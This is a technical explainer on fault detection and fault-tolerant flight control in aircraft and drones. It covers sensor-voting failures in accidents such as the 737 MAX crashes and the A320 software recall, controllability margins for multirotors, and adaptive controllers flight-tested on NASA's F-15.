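The stall warning sounded at 99 knots. Investigators knew the third sensor was working because the warning came at close to the correct angle of attack. By the time it sounded, the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser fully nose-up. When the crew applied full thrust, the engines pitched the nose up further, and the crew lost control. The recordings ended 62 seconds after the first warning.

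The frozen sensors could have been detected because their readings had not changed for about 40 minutes, although the aircraft had climbed, descended and slowed down. A test for unchanging readings might have caught this, but it would have needed a long confirmation time, because a healthy sensor's readings also change little in smooth cruise.

The aircraft did have a check that compared two estimates of its weight. One came from the weight at take-off minus the fuel burned. The other came from the angle of attack, because in level flight

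weight = lift = ½ρV²S × C_L

where ρ is the air density, V is the airspeed, S is the wing area, and C_L is a lift coefficient that depends on the angle of attack. If the measured angle is frozen, a 10% fall in airspeed reduces the calculated weight by 19%, while the real weight hardly changes. A message appeared telling the crew to check the weight, but they didn't notice it. Even if they had, an incorrect take-off weight could have produced the same message.

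Six years later, two sensors froze on an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board, soon after it left Bilbao. According to the BFU, Germany's accident investigators, the first sensor's reading stayed at 4.2° from eight minutes after take-off. The security firm Pen Test Partners explains that the voting software discarded the one valid reading. The same voting failure had removed the stall protection on the earlier flight. This time the protection was still active, and the failure triggered it, pushing the nose down when there was no danger of a stall. The aircraft was high enough for the pilots to recover.

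### A single sensor on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, originally used only one of them at a time. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when the measured angle was too high, so one wrong reading was enough to activate it.

On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, the left angle-of-attack sensor failed shortly after take-off. Its reading rose to about 75°, while the right sensor read near 15°. According to the BEA's comments on the Ethiopian report, the false value set off the left stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. MCAS then pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board. Fear of Landing's *The BEA Weighs In* reports that the BEA concluded an object, most likely a bird, had broken the sensor's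 vane. A false reading had also activated MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed less than five months earlier, killing 189 people.

The 737 MAX could have avoided this without a third sensor or a diagnosis. Pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS, so the software could have switched it off when the two sensors disagreed. In Boeing's revised version, MCAS stays off if the readings differ by 5.5° or more. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, requiring agreement would reduce false activations from about one in 10,000 hours to about one in a million hours, and shared failures would cause nearly all of those that remain.

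Two copies are enough for a function that the aircraft can lose safely. A function that must keep working after a fault needs either a third copy or other evidence about which copy is right.

### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark pitched down without a command at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the NTSB's records. The autopilot stayed engaged and corrected the pitch after four or five seconds. The BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* adds that the event probably happened while control was switching between ELACs.

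AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* quotes the airline's fault report, which listed the second ELAC as the cause. Mechanics replaced it, and the new unit passed its tests. But four weeks later, regulators ordered airlines to remove version L104 of the computer from all affected aircraft before their next flight. They allowed only a short series of flights without passengers to reach a repair site. Most airlines could comply by returning to the previous version, L103+.

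The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 of the 2,007 US-registered A320-family aircraft needed the change. The regulators feared that an uncommanded elevator movement could, in the worst case, overload the aircraft's structure.

The cause is still uncertain. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, calls an ELAC malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". Airbus's preliminary assessment raised a concern about the software's design. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update designed to protect against in-flight loss* reports that investigators suspected a solar particle strike, and that the withdrawn software was an update meant to prevent loss of control.

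A particle can flip a stored bit without damaging the computer. Daniels (2026) explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that redundant channels are the main defence, because a single particle affects only one channel and the others can outvote it. Error-correcting memory also helps, but it doesn't protect values inside the processor.

Software can also protect important values by storing them more than once. Daniels worked on the A380's landing-gear software, which kept three copies of each critical value, one of them with every bit flipped, so 1011 would be stored as 1011, 1011 and 0100. If a particle changed one copy, the software could restore it from the others. The flipped copy also helps reveal a fault that affects all three. If something set them all to zero, the flipped copy would no longer be the opposite of the other two, whereas three ordinary copies would still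 agree.

Daniels guesses that L104 contained a new function that the other channels did not cross-check and that had too little protection in software. If so, a random event affected one computer and a design flaw let the error reach the elevators, rather than all the computers failing together. Every L104 computer would have had that flaw, so replacing the faulty unit with another of the same version would not have solved the problem.

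### Errors that every channel shares

Dissimilar channels may still be built to the same requirements. Hübener and colleagues point out that engineers usually develop a flight-control law from one set. If a requirement is wrong, two teams can implement it perfectly on different computers, and both computers can issue the same dangerous command. The paper cites earlier work that found nearly all serious incidents involving software came from flawed requirements rather than coding errors.

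MCAS fits this description. A second channel built to the same requirements would have read the same sensor and pushed the nose down too.

Careful development is the usual defence, but in its guidance for vertical take-off aircraft, EASA tells manufacturers to avoid relying on it alone as far as practicable. Hübener and colleagues therefore propose a monitor with its own, much simpler requirements. It checks whether the aircraft's behaviour is plausible, without recalculating the correct command. For example, it trips if the pilot moves the roll control more than halfway and the aircraft rolls at less than 3.4 degrees per second. It also trips if the overspeed protection is active, the pilot is not commanding pitch, and the elevators are moving in a direction that would increase the speed.

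The team built 24 such checks and tested them in a simulation of a small twin-engined jet. To imitate the worst effects of a wrong requirement, they replaced commands with runaways or frozen values and put errors into the control law's code. They identified 26 failures that would be catastrophic in at least one of the flight conditions they examined. They also flew the simulated aircraft without faults through turbulence and hard manoeuvres to look for false alarms.

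The simulation does not include the response to an alarm. The proposal assumes that the aircraft can switch to another control law, perhaps one simple enough for engineers to prove free of errors. Switching would help if an error in the original law made the aircraft roll too slowly. But a damaged aileron could also slow the roll and trip the same check, and a new control law would not repair the aileron.

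### Models or copies

Many early papers on model-based fault detection began by arguing that mathematical models should replace spare hardware because it is heavy, expensive and liable to fail itself. Zolghadri, who develops such models himself, thinks this argument can be very misleading for aerospace vehicles. He argues that engineers should build models into the existing redundant system to supplement the spare hardware.

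The main industrial argument for the threshold check for runaways is its simplicity. According to Zolghadri, the check covers enough faults and does not raise false alarms. Engineers and operators can understand and manage it, and it fits existing certification processes. A manufacturer has little reason to replace it unless a new method improves either fault detection or the false alarm rate without worsening the other. The A320 recall supports this caution, since airlines had to remove an update intended to make the aircraft safer.

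Manufacturers are more willing to add a monitor than to change a control law. A monitor runs alongside the control loop, so it can't destabilise the aircraft unless an alarm triggers an action. A new control law can affect every normal flight, and even a change intended only for faults may require long and expensive certification of the fault-free aircraft.

Zolghadri also blames the way research is organised. Engineers rate a technology's maturity from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for equipment proven in flight. Universities mostly work at levels 1 to 3, and industry is comfortable from level 6 upwards. Few projects cover levels 4 and 5, which involve validating a method in realistic conditions. He counted around 4,000 papers on fault detection across all engineering fields in a decade, but very few of the methods had reached aircraft in service. The oscillation monitors on the A380 and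 later the A350 are among the exceptions.

Researchers still have a good case for using models where simple checks are weak. Zolghadri accepts that existing monitors handle clear-cut failures well but says subtle faults and slow drifts need more sophisticated methods. Models can also expose a common-cause failure that voting hides. On the XL Airways flight, the calculation of weight from lift contradicted the two frozen sensors and needed no extra hardware.

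However, while a model can estimate what a missing sensor would have measured, it can't move an aileron or lift a drone. Airliners would still need several actuators even if diagnosis were perfect, so that the others can move a control surface after one fails.

Small drones can carry fewer duplicate components. Sensors on a chip weigh very little, so even a small drone can carry two or three, although sensors on the same circuit board share its vibration, temperature and power supply. A spare rotor is much heavier because it needs its own motor, propeller and arm. For a quadrotor like the 1.15 kg one in the rotor-failure tests, using a model to detect the fault and then changing the controller is often the only option.

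A model can also provide a third estimate without the expense of another sensor. Suppose a fixed-wing drone's two airspeed sensors read 20 and 12 metres per second. From the throttle setting and pitch angle, the model predicts 19, with a standard deviation of 2. The first reading is half a standard deviation from the prediction and the second is 3.5, so the software should use the first. But if ice blocks both sensors and both read 12, a majority vote would reject the model's estimate, even though it is the only correct value. The software should treat such a disagreement between the model and the sensors as a possible common-cause failure.

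## How much control is left after a failure

Even a correct diagnosis cannot save an aircraft whose remaining actuators are too weak to balance it. A control law coordinates the actuators but can't increase the maximum force they can produce. Engineers therefore must work out which forces and moments a damaged aircraft can still produce, and whether steady flight requires any outside that range.

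### The balance test

Suppose an aircraft has two ailerons, and each can produce a rolling moment of up to 50 units in either direction. Together they can produce any total from −100 to +100. Flying with the wings level takes a total of zero, the middle of that range.

A jammed aileron can leave an aircraft with less control than losing the surface altogether. If one aileron comes loose and trails in the airflow, the other still covers −50 to +50. If one jams at +30 instead, the range becomes −20 to +80. That range still includes zero, but the ailerons can't oppose a gust that needs more than 20 units in the negative direction. If the aileron jams at +50, the range is 0 to +100. The healthy aileron can then hold the wings level only at full deflection, which leaves nothing to stop a roll in the positive direction.

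A real aircraft has to balance several forces and moments at once. Du, Quan and colleagues (2014), in *Controllability Analysis for Multirotor Helicopter Rotor Degradation and Failure*, work out the test for multirotors near hover. Each rotor's lift lies between zero and some maximum, and a matrix converts the list of lifts f into the total thrust and the roll, pitch and yaw moments:

F = B_f f

Putting every permitted f through this equation gives the attainable set, a solid shape in four dimensions. Hovering requires the point G, where thrust equals weight and all three moments are zero. The hexacopters in the paper are fully controllable only if G lies strictly inside the set. The margin is the distance from G to the nearest point on the boundary. It mixes newtons with newton-metres, so its size is useful mainly for comparing similar aircraft. Whether it is above zero, however, doesn't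 depend on the units.

The standard test for controllability can miss this problem because it assumes that actuators can push both ways, but an ordinary rotor can only push upwards. Some of the hexacopters below pass the test and still can't hold a steady hover against a gust.

### A quadcopter with three rotors

On a quadcopter, opposite rotors spin in the same direction and neighbours spin in opposite directions. Each rotor also twists the body against its own rotation. If l is the arm length and κ is the twist per unit of lift, a steady hover requires

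l(f₂ − f₄) = 0, l(f₃ − f₁) = 0 and κ(f₁ − f₂ + f₃ − f₄) = 0

The only solution is for each rotor to carry a quarter of the weight. If rotor 4 stops, the first equation requires rotor 2 to stop too. Rotors 1 and 3 then each carry half the weight and twist the body the same way, so the drone spins faster until air resistance balances the twist.

The controller stops regulating the heading but still regulates height and position. *Upset Recovery Control for Quadrotors Subjected to a Complete Rotor Failure* (2020) describes this state as relaxed hovering. The drone spins about the average direction of its thrust, and the controller steers by tilting that direction slightly.

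A quadcopter can carry its weight on two propellers only if all four together could lift more than twice that weight. The 0.5 kg quadcopter that Mueller and D'Andrea flew on two propellers in *Stability and control of a quadrocopter* met this condition comfortably in theory, since each propeller needed to lift 2.45 newtons and could lift 3.8. Its predicted spin rate was the propellers' torque-to-thrust ratio times the weight, divided by the body's drag coefficient, which gives 30 radians per second, or nearly five turns a second.

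The propellers lost thrust because the drone's whole body was spinning, and the drone settled about 2.4 metres below its target height. It was then running the propellers at settings that should have produced about 3 newtons each, which left roughly half the expected thrust reserve.

After losing one propeller, a quadcopter can keep the opposite one running at reduced lift. Once the body is spinning about a tilted axis, gyroscopic effects can balance some lift from that propeller. Mueller and D'Andrea designed it to produce half as much lift as each of the other two, which gave the controller a second way to correct the tilt and kept the drone closer to its target. In one flight, they disabled a propeller at a height of 2 metres. The drone used two propellers to build up spin, switched to the three-propeller controller after 0.62 seconds, moved a metre sideways on command and landed softly.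 The experiment did not include fault detection.

The drone could not fly on one propeller because that required 5.37 newtons of thrust and the propeller could produce at most 3.8. Flight on one propeller was instead simulated with the thrust limit doubled.

An ordinary autopilot may also be unable to handle the spin. In *Spinning Quadrotor*, Parkala and Kandath (2026) built a drone that spins on purpose to save power and flew it with the standard PX4 autopilot. It hovered stably at spin rates up to 8 to 10 radians per second but began to oscillate at higher rates, partly because the motors and the state estimator could not keep up.

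With one rotor weakened but still working, Mueller and D'Andrea's drone could in principle keep full control, including of its heading, as long as that rotor retained more than about a third of its maximum lift. This is possible because each rotor carries only a quarter of the weight in a normal hover. Below that threshold, the drone would have to spin. If the diagnosis puts the remaining effectiveness at 40%, give or take 10 points, the true value could be on either side of the threshold, so the software can't reliably choose the right response.

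### Six rotors and the order they spin in

A hexacopter has two more rotors than it needs, but it can still lose full control when one fails. The example that Du and colleagues analyse weighs 15 newtons, and any five of its rotors can lift twice that. With the standard arrangement, in which spin directions alternate around the ring, it loses full control whichever rotor fails.

Michieletto, Ryll and Franchi (2018), in *Fundamental Actuation Properties of Multirotors*, give a geometrical explanation. On a standard hexacopter, opposite rotors spin in opposite directions, so the moments they produce are exact opposites in roll, pitch and yaw together. If g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the moments per unit of lift from the first three rotors, the total is

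moment = g₁(f₁ − f₄) + g₂(f₂ − f₅) + g₃(f₃ − f₆)

Each bracket can be positive or negative, so the drone can produce a moment in any direction. If rotor 6 stops, the last bracket becomes f₃, which can't be negative, and the drone can no longer produce half of all moments. To hover without turning, it has to stop rotor 3 as well, and the other four rotors can only produce moments in a single plane.

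If rotor 6 only weakens, the last bracket can still go negative, though not as far. The drone keeps full control with a smaller margin, as long as the other rotors can make up the lost lift.

Changing the rotors' spin directions helps the aircraft keep control after a failure. The table lists the rotors in order around the ring, with P for clockwise and N for anticlockwise. The margins come from Du and colleagues.

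| Failed rotor | Margin, PNPNPN | Margin, PPNNPN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.49 | 1.13 |
| 1 or 4 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 5 or 6 | 0 | 0 |

In the second arrangement, rotors 2 and 5 spin one way and rotors 3 and 6 the other. If rotor 1 or 4 fails, those four still work like a quadcopter. The drone can keep full control after four of the six possible failures, but it has about a quarter less margin on every normal flight.

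A standard hexacopter can also survive the loss of a rotor by giving up control of its heading, if its remaining rotors are strong enough. In *Controllability Analysis and Degraded Control for a Class of Hexacopters*, Du, Quan and Cai (2013) prove that with a common way of dividing the lift, each rotor must be able to lift more than 5/18 of the aircraft's weight, because the two rotors next to the dead one each carry that share. The next two carry 3/18 each, and the opposite rotor carries 2/18. A different division could lower the requirement to a quarter of the weight, but no further.

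The 1.5 kg prototype could carry about 0.7 kg of cargo before it reached the 5/18 limit. In a simulation with rotors just below the limit, the drone went out of control. In a real flight, the researchers cut the power to one rotor. The controller, which had information identifying the failed rotor, kept the drone level until a pilot landed it by remote control.

### Rotors that tilt

Michieletto and colleagues show that a hexacopter can hover on any five rotors without spinning if all its rotors are permanently tilted inwards or outwards, though tilted rotors waste some thrust by pushing against each other. Arranging the rotors in a Y shape, with two at the end of each of three arms, also works. Tilting the rotors alternately to either side lets a healthy drone push itself sideways without leaning, but it does not help after a failure, because the moments of opposite rotors stay exactly opposed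 and losing one rotor still removes half of the attainable moments.

Recent designs use servos to tilt the rotors in flight. *Preserving Full 6-DOF Actuation Under Abrupt Total Rotor Failures* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares hexacopters whose rotors tilt about two axes, one axis or none. It defines each drone's margins as the largest force or torque the drone can add in every direction while hovering level.

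| Rotors lost | Force margin, two axes | Torque margin, two axes | Torque margin, one axis | Torque margin, fixed rotors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9 N | 8.42 N·m | 8.17 N·m | 0.42 N·m |
| One | 33.5 N | 4.36 N·m | 4.14 N·m | 0 |
| Two opposite | 32.4 N | 2.91 N·m | 2.78 N·m | 0 |
| Two neighbours | 2.7 N | 0.74 N·m | 0.22 N·m | 0 |
| Three alternate | 15.9 N | 1.41 N·m | 1.40 N·m | 0 |
| Three neighbours | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

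Most of the benefit comes from the first tilting axis. Fixed rotors can turn the body only through the weak twist each one produces, while a tilted rotor pushes sideways at the end of a long arm. The position of the failed rotors can matter more than their number. Losing three alternate rotors leaves almost twice the torque margin and about six times the force margin that remain after losing two adjacent rotors.

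With this much spare control authority, the drone may not need a diagnosis. Yang and colleagues flew it with controllers that treat a lost rotor as an unknown disturbance and cancel its effects. In the hovering flights shown in the paper, the drone held a 45° roll angle with up to three rotors off, but never two adjacent ones. The comparison also assumes that the tilting mechanisms keep working. The two servos on each rotor add weight, and any of the twelve can jam.

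Tilting rotors can help a quadcopter too. Wang, You and Baghdadi (2025), in *A Tilting-Rotor Enhanced Quadcopter Fault-Tolerant Control*, simulate a 2.1 kg drone in an 8 metre-per-second wind when one motor loses half its speed. The ordinary version crashes, while the tilting version holds its position and heading.

A better controller would probably not have saved the ordinary version. If the fault halves the motor's throttle, that rotor can produce at most about 2.3 newtons by the paper's thrust formula, but a normal hover needs 5.2. Letting the drone spin would have left it with only about 4% more lift than its weight. Tilting restores control of the heading but can't add lift, so the successful simulated flight had little lift to spare.

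### Landing with one elevon

A fixed-wing aircraft has an advantage over a multirotor because its wings keep producing lift after an actuator fails. If it is naturally stable, it also tends to return to steady flight without control input. Venkataraman and Seiler relied on this in their University of Minnesota study, *Fault-Tolerant Flight Control Using One Aerodynamic Control Surface*. Their 1.28 kg drone had a propeller and only two control surfaces, called elevons, which act as ailerons when they move in opposite directions and as an elevator when they move together.

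With one elevon stuck, the controller had the other elevon and the throttle. Moving a single elevon both rolls and pitches the aircraft, so the controller could not adjust roll and pitch separately. Venkataraman and Seiler prioritized roll, because the drone has to turn to reach a landing site, and relied on the aircraft's natural stability for pitch. They kept the elevon's movements slow enough to avoid setting off a rapid nodding motion at 2.3 cycles per second.

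The throttle controlled the drone's total energy, which combines height and speed. This did not prevent the phugoid, a slow cycle in which an aircraft repeatedly climbs and dives, exchanging speed and height. To damp it, the controller gave extra weight to errors in speed. Too much weight would have made the controller ignore height, so the team used flight tests to choose a compromise.

The team made six flights with the right elevon fixed at 5° trailing edge up, and the faulty-flight controller was active for about nine minutes in each. The software received the fault information directly, so it did not have to diagnose the fault. The drone attempted four automatic approaches to a virtual runway 100 feet above the ground and completed all of them. At that height, the pilot removed the fault and took over. The drone could have continued to the ground, but it would have landed hard because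 it could not raise its nose for touchdown while keeping its wings level.

The danger was greatest just after the fault. In one flight, the drone pitched up to about 25° within four seconds of the fault, climbed 32 metres and slowed to 10.2 metres per second, below the controller's normal minimum of 13, which was set to prevent a stall. The drone took about half a minute to settle, and then flew a metre per second slower than commanded.

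Venkataraman and Seiler estimate that the drone can tolerate a jam up to 7° above or 5° below the elevon's normal position for level flight. The elevon has a 50° range, so a jam in about three quarters of it would make steady, level flight impossible with any controller.

### Flying on the engines alone

After United Airlines flight 232 lost its hydraulics in 1989, the crew's only useful actuators were the two wing engines. Dennis Fitch, a DC-10 instructor travelling as a passenger, had studied an earlier accident of the same kind and helped work the throttles.

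Increasing the thrust of both engines lifts the nose, partly because the engines hang below the aircraft's centre of gravity. Increasing it on only one side turns the aircraft. The outer wing then moves faster and produces more lift, so the aircraft banks into the turn.

Speed is harder to control. The position of the tail surfaces largely determines the speed at which the aircraft balances, so extra thrust mostly makes it climb. Without hydraulics, the crew also can't extend the flaps, so they have to land fast.

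The phugoid adds to the difficulty. Its period is roughly π√2 × V/g, where V is the airspeed and g is the acceleration due to gravity, which is seven seconds for the Minnesota drone and about 50 seconds for an airliner at 110 metres per second. Because the engines respond slowly, a pilot has to change the thrust well before the aircraft reaches the top or bottom of each cycle, and a mistimed correction makes the next cycle larger.

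A computer can time these thrust corrections better than a pilot can. Early attempts on real aircraft went badly because developers had relied on simulators whose engines all gave the same thrust and responded instantly. Later software allowed for uneven thrust and delayed response. NASA used computer-controlled thrust to land an F-15 fighter in 1993 and an MD-11 airliner in 1995, without using the control surfaces.

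Both test aircraft were undamaged, so these landings show that engines can provide enough control when the rest of the aircraft is intact. They may not if the aircraft is damaged. In 1985, Japan Air Lines flight 123 lost most of its fin as well as its hydraulics. The crew kept the Boeing 747 in the air for 32 minutes before it hit a mountain, killing 520 of the 524 people on board. In 2003, a missile disabled the hydraulics of a DHL Airbus A300 over Baghdad, but its tail was intact and the crew landed safely using thrust alone.

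### Why the safe limits change

The margin also changes during a flight. Suppose balancing uneven engine thrust takes 60% of the rudder's authority at 200 knots. The rudder's force falls with the square of the airspeed, while the uneven thrust stays about the same. At 160 knots, the aircraft needs 94% of the rudder's authority, and below 155 knots it can't fly straight at that power setting. It could seem controllable in cruise and then go out of control as it slows to land. Slowing down has less effect if a surface is jammed, because the moment from the jammed surface and the moments from the surfaces opposing it both weaken as airspeed falls.

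At 2,000 metres, a propeller turning at a given speed produces about 18% less thrust than at sea level because the air is thinner. Mueller and D'Andrea's quadcopter, flying on two propellers, would have almost no spare thrust at that height.

The way an aircraft is loaded changes what its actuators have to balance. On Delta flight 1080, whose elevator jammed in a position that pushed the nose up, the cabin crew moved passengers forward to help bring it down. Small differences in mass and balance also changed the effect of the fault on the Minnesota drone. The same 5° jam slowed the drone in five of the six flights but sped it up in the other, because the elevon's normal position on that flight was further up.

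An autopilot normally keeps the aircraft inside a flight envelope, the range of speeds, heights and manoeuvres that its designers judged safe. After damage, the aircraft may no longer be able to balance in some parts of that envelope. With the right elevon stuck, Venkataraman and Seiler let their drone bank 35° to the left but only 20° to the right, because banking further right would have pushed the nose down. At 14.4 metres per second, its tightest turn had a radius of 30 metres to the left and 58 metres to the right.

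They calculated those limits in advance for a known fault. An aircraft with an unexpected fault would have to calculate its own by adding the diagnosed damage to its model and repeating the balance test for each speed, height and bank angle it might need. An error in the diagnosis would carry over into the limits, so the aircraft should check them in flight while it is still high enough to recover. In the rudder example, slowing from 200 to 180 knots would raise the effort from 60% to 74%. From those two readings, the software could predict that the limit is 155 knots without the aircraft flying close to that speed.

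## Control laws for a damaged aircraft

An aircraft with enough control authority left can still crash if its control law uses that authority badly. A law designed for the undamaged aircraft may keep sending commands to a stuck surface, or respond too weakly because it is tuned for fully effective surfaces. The main methods for handling this differ in what information about the fault they require.

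| Method | What it needs to know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Passive robust control | Nothing, if the fault is within the range the designers allowed for | Worse performance on every normal flight |
| Control allocation | Which actuator is faulty and where it has stuck | A wrong diagnosis |
| Adaptive control | Nothing in advance, because it learns from the tracking error | Oscillation if it learns too fast |
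| Incremental inversion | The aircraft's measured accelerations | Noisy or late measurements |
| Predictive control | An updated model and the new actuator limits | Heavy computation and model errors |
| Reinforcement learning | Simulated examples of faults, during training | Faults unlike those in training |

### One law for every fault

A passive controller uses the same law before and after a fault. If the law is u = −Kx, the faulty aircraft obeys

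x′ = (A − BΛK)x + d

and the designer looks for a single K that keeps this stable for every Λ in a chosen range. The price is a law that is too strong for the healthy aircraft. Suppose a disturbance in roll has to die away equally fast when the ailerons have lost half their effectiveness. K then has to be twice as large, so the healthy aircraft reacts twice as strongly to every error in its gyroscope.

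A passive controller can also cancel the total effect of a fault without identifying its cause, as Yang and colleagues showed on a hexacopter with tilting rotors. One of their two versions changes the total commanded force and moment. The other uses changes in the drone's momentum to estimate the force and moment the rotors are actually producing, then adjusts the rotor commands until the estimate matches the commanded values. Using only its onboard sensors, the drone flew through a narrow frame and wrote on a surface. The design covers only failures that leave the drone with full control of its position and attitude.

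Airliners use a simple form of active control, in which the flight computers switch between a few fixed laws. Goupil, Boada-Bauxell and colleagues (2014), in *AIRBUS efforts towards advanced real-time Fault Diagnosis and Fault Tolerant Control*, describe how the computers on Airbus aircraft go from the "normal" law to a more robust "alternate" law and then, if necessary, to a "direct" law that gives the pilot much less help. The redundant hardware supplies the diagnosis. This approach fits existing certification rules, but the aircraft becomes harder to fly as more of its systems fail. The approach also relies on a pilot to take over the work, and an autonomous aircraft doesn't have one.

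Airbus and its partners started a three-year project in 2013 to keep the normal control law working for longer after a fault. One of their test cases shows why this still depends on diagnosis. At high air loads, a healthy actuator may not have enough hydraulic power to move its control surface, so the surface seems stuck until the load falls. If the software permanently stopped using the surface, the aircraft would lose a working part.

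### Dividing the work among the remaining surfaces

Control allocation keeps the law that decides how much turning moment the aircraft needs and changes only how the allocator divides that moment among the actuators. After a jam, the allocator looks for commands that satisfy

B_h u_h + B_s ū = v

within the actuators' limits. Here v is the demanded moment, u_h is the set of commands to the healthy actuators, ū is the position of the stuck ones, and B_h and B_s are their strengths.

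Suppose three surfaces control an aircraft's roll. The left and right ailerons each have a strength of 1, and the tail has a strength of 0.5. Each can move between −1 and +1, with positive values rolling the aircraft to the right. The control law sets the required roll moment at 1. A common rule deflects each surface in proportion to its strength, so each aileron moves 4/9 and the tail moves 2/9. The total moment is 4/9 + 4/9 + ½ × 2/9 = 1.

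The left aileron then jams at −0.3.

| Response | Left aileron | Right aileron | Tail | Moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | −0.3 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Correct diagnosis | −0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Right aileron switched off by mistake | −0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

If the jam is diagnosed correctly, the allocator has the two healthy surfaces produce a total of 1.3 to make up for it. The proportional rule would assign 1.04 to the right aileron, which is above its limit of 1, so the allocator holds the aileron at 1 and gives the rest to the tail.

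In the last row, the software has correctly estimated the stuck angle but assigned it to the right aileron instead of the left. It switches off the right aileron, which returns to centre. The software then commands 1 from the left aileron, which can't move, and 0.6 from the tail, which only cancels the jam's effect.

A wrong diagnosis can be worse than none, and feedback makes the difference between the first and last rows larger. Without a diagnosis, the aircraft rolls too slowly, so the control law keeps raising its demand. Once the demand reaches 2.7, the right aileron is at 1, the tail is at 0.6, and the aircraft gets the full moment it needs. After the wrong diagnosis, only the tail still responds, so no demand can produce a moment greater than 0.2.

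The damage depends on what a surface does when the software switches it off. If the right aileron held its position of 0.44 instead of returning to centre, the moment would be 0.44, a better result than making no change.

Cai and Lovera combine an allocator with a robust law. In their simulations, the combination handles more complicated faults than the robust law does alone. Leaving the main law unchanged also avoids the jolt that can follow a switch between laws. However, the simulations assume a perfect diagnosis, so they correspond to the middle row of the table.

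### Learning from the error

An adaptive controller adjusts its own parameters in flight to reduce the tracking error. Suppose a fault has the same effect as an unwanted aileron deflection θ. The controller subtracts an estimate, θ̂, from its command and updates the estimate continuously:

θ̂′ = γbe

Here e is the actual roll rate minus the desired one, b is the strength of the ailerons, and γ sets how fast the controller learns. If the aircraft rolls too far right, the estimate θ̂ rises and the command moves left. This one-parameter version is the same as the integral action that masks faults in an ordinary autopilot. More elaborate versions replace θ̂ with a weighted sum of several signals, often a small neural network, and learn the weights. They can compensate for a jam that makes the aircraft roll whenever it pitches.

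Engineers usually prove that such a controller is stable with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that measures the total error and can never increase. If the rest of the control law makes the error die away at rate k, then

e′ = −ke + b(θ − θ̂)

and a suitable function is

V = ½e² + (θ − θ̂)²/2γ

Substituting the two equations for e′ and θ̂′ gives V′ = −ke², which is never positive. If e and θ̂ are both zero when the fault occurs, the roll-rate error can therefore never exceed θ/√γ.

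Faster learning strengthens this guarantee, but the proof assumes that the controller acts without delay. The table shows the effect of a delay when θ is half of full aileron, full aileron produces 12 degrees per second squared, and k is 1 per second.

| Learning rate γ | Maximum roll-rate error with no delay | Delay that makes the aircraft unstable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 10° per second | 1.2 s |
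| 0.01 | 5° per second | 0.55 s |
| 0.04 | 2.5° per second | 0.16 s |
| 0.16 | 1.25° per second | 0.04 s |

The proof also doesn't show that the controller has learned the right cause. If the controller has several weights, different combinations can cancel the same error in steady flight, and some of them will be wrong when the aircraft manoeuvres.

*Adaptive UAV Control with Sensor and Actuator Faults Recovery* (2025) applies adaptive control to a fixed-wing drone in conditions such as icing. A neural network learns the effects of weakened actuators, while an observer estimates sensor errors. In simulation, the drone flew safely with both kinds of fault, but the same controller failed without the sensor-error estimates. The proof assumes that the network can represent the actuator fault exactly, and the paper reports no flight tests.

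### NASA's F-15 tests

In early 2006, NASA began testing adaptive neural networks on a heavily modified F-15 fighter. To imitate a jam, software held the left stabilator in a fixed position. The stabilators are the moving tail surfaces that provide most of this aircraft's pitch and roll control. With one fixed, pulling the stick back produced half the usual pitching moment and made the aircraft roll more than it pitched.

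The main control law used dynamic inversion, which uses a model of the healthy aircraft to calculate the surface movements needed for a desired acceleration. The network added a correction based on the remaining error and received no information about the jam. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* (Burken, Hanson and colleagues, 2009) compares the original network with a revised one. Pilots used the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst, to rate how easily they could hold a precise position in formation.

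| Stabilator fixed at its normal position | No network | Original network | Revised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pilot rating | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Peak roll-rate error | About 14° per second | About the same or worse | 7° per second |

On average, the original network therefore made the aircraft slightly harder to fly. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports more mixed results for individual tests. In one test, the network reduced the unwanted roll by about 30%, and the pilot said the aircraft felt more responsive. But the other pilot experienced a roll oscillation in two tests and rated roll control 7 in both.

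These oscillations came partly from a safeguard called a dead zone, a range of small errors that the network ignored so that it would not keep adjusting itself on a healthy aircraft. The designers set it at 120% of the errors they saw in simulated manoeuvres. In flight, the network learned a link from roll to pitch that reduced the unwanted coupling but distorted the roll response. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that one larger weight in the roll network would have corrected this. The network never learned that weight because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, even during the oscillation.

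Burken and colleagues identify another cause. One input to the original network was the output of the ordinary feedback controller, which rises and falls with the error. The network could therefore reduce any error by strengthening the feedback. This stronger feedback, combined with a delay of four to five computing cycles (50 to 62 milliseconds) between the network and the flight computer, produced oscillations. The oscillations increased the error, which made the network strengthen the feedback further. In the simple example above, a delay of this length would destabilise the fastest learner.

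The revised network no longer used that input. It also had a smaller dead zone in roll, of 2 degrees per second, and learned more slowly during large manoeuvres. Its weights shrank gradually unless the error maintained them.

The drop in roll-rate error is better evidence of the improvement than the pilot ratings, which came from very few flights and can change as pilots adapt. One pilot rated the jammed aircraft 5 for precise flying without the network, then 3 on a later date with the same jam. An autonomous aircraft would remove that source of variation, but it would also lack a pilot who could learn to cancel the roll by moving the stick diagonally, as these pilots did.

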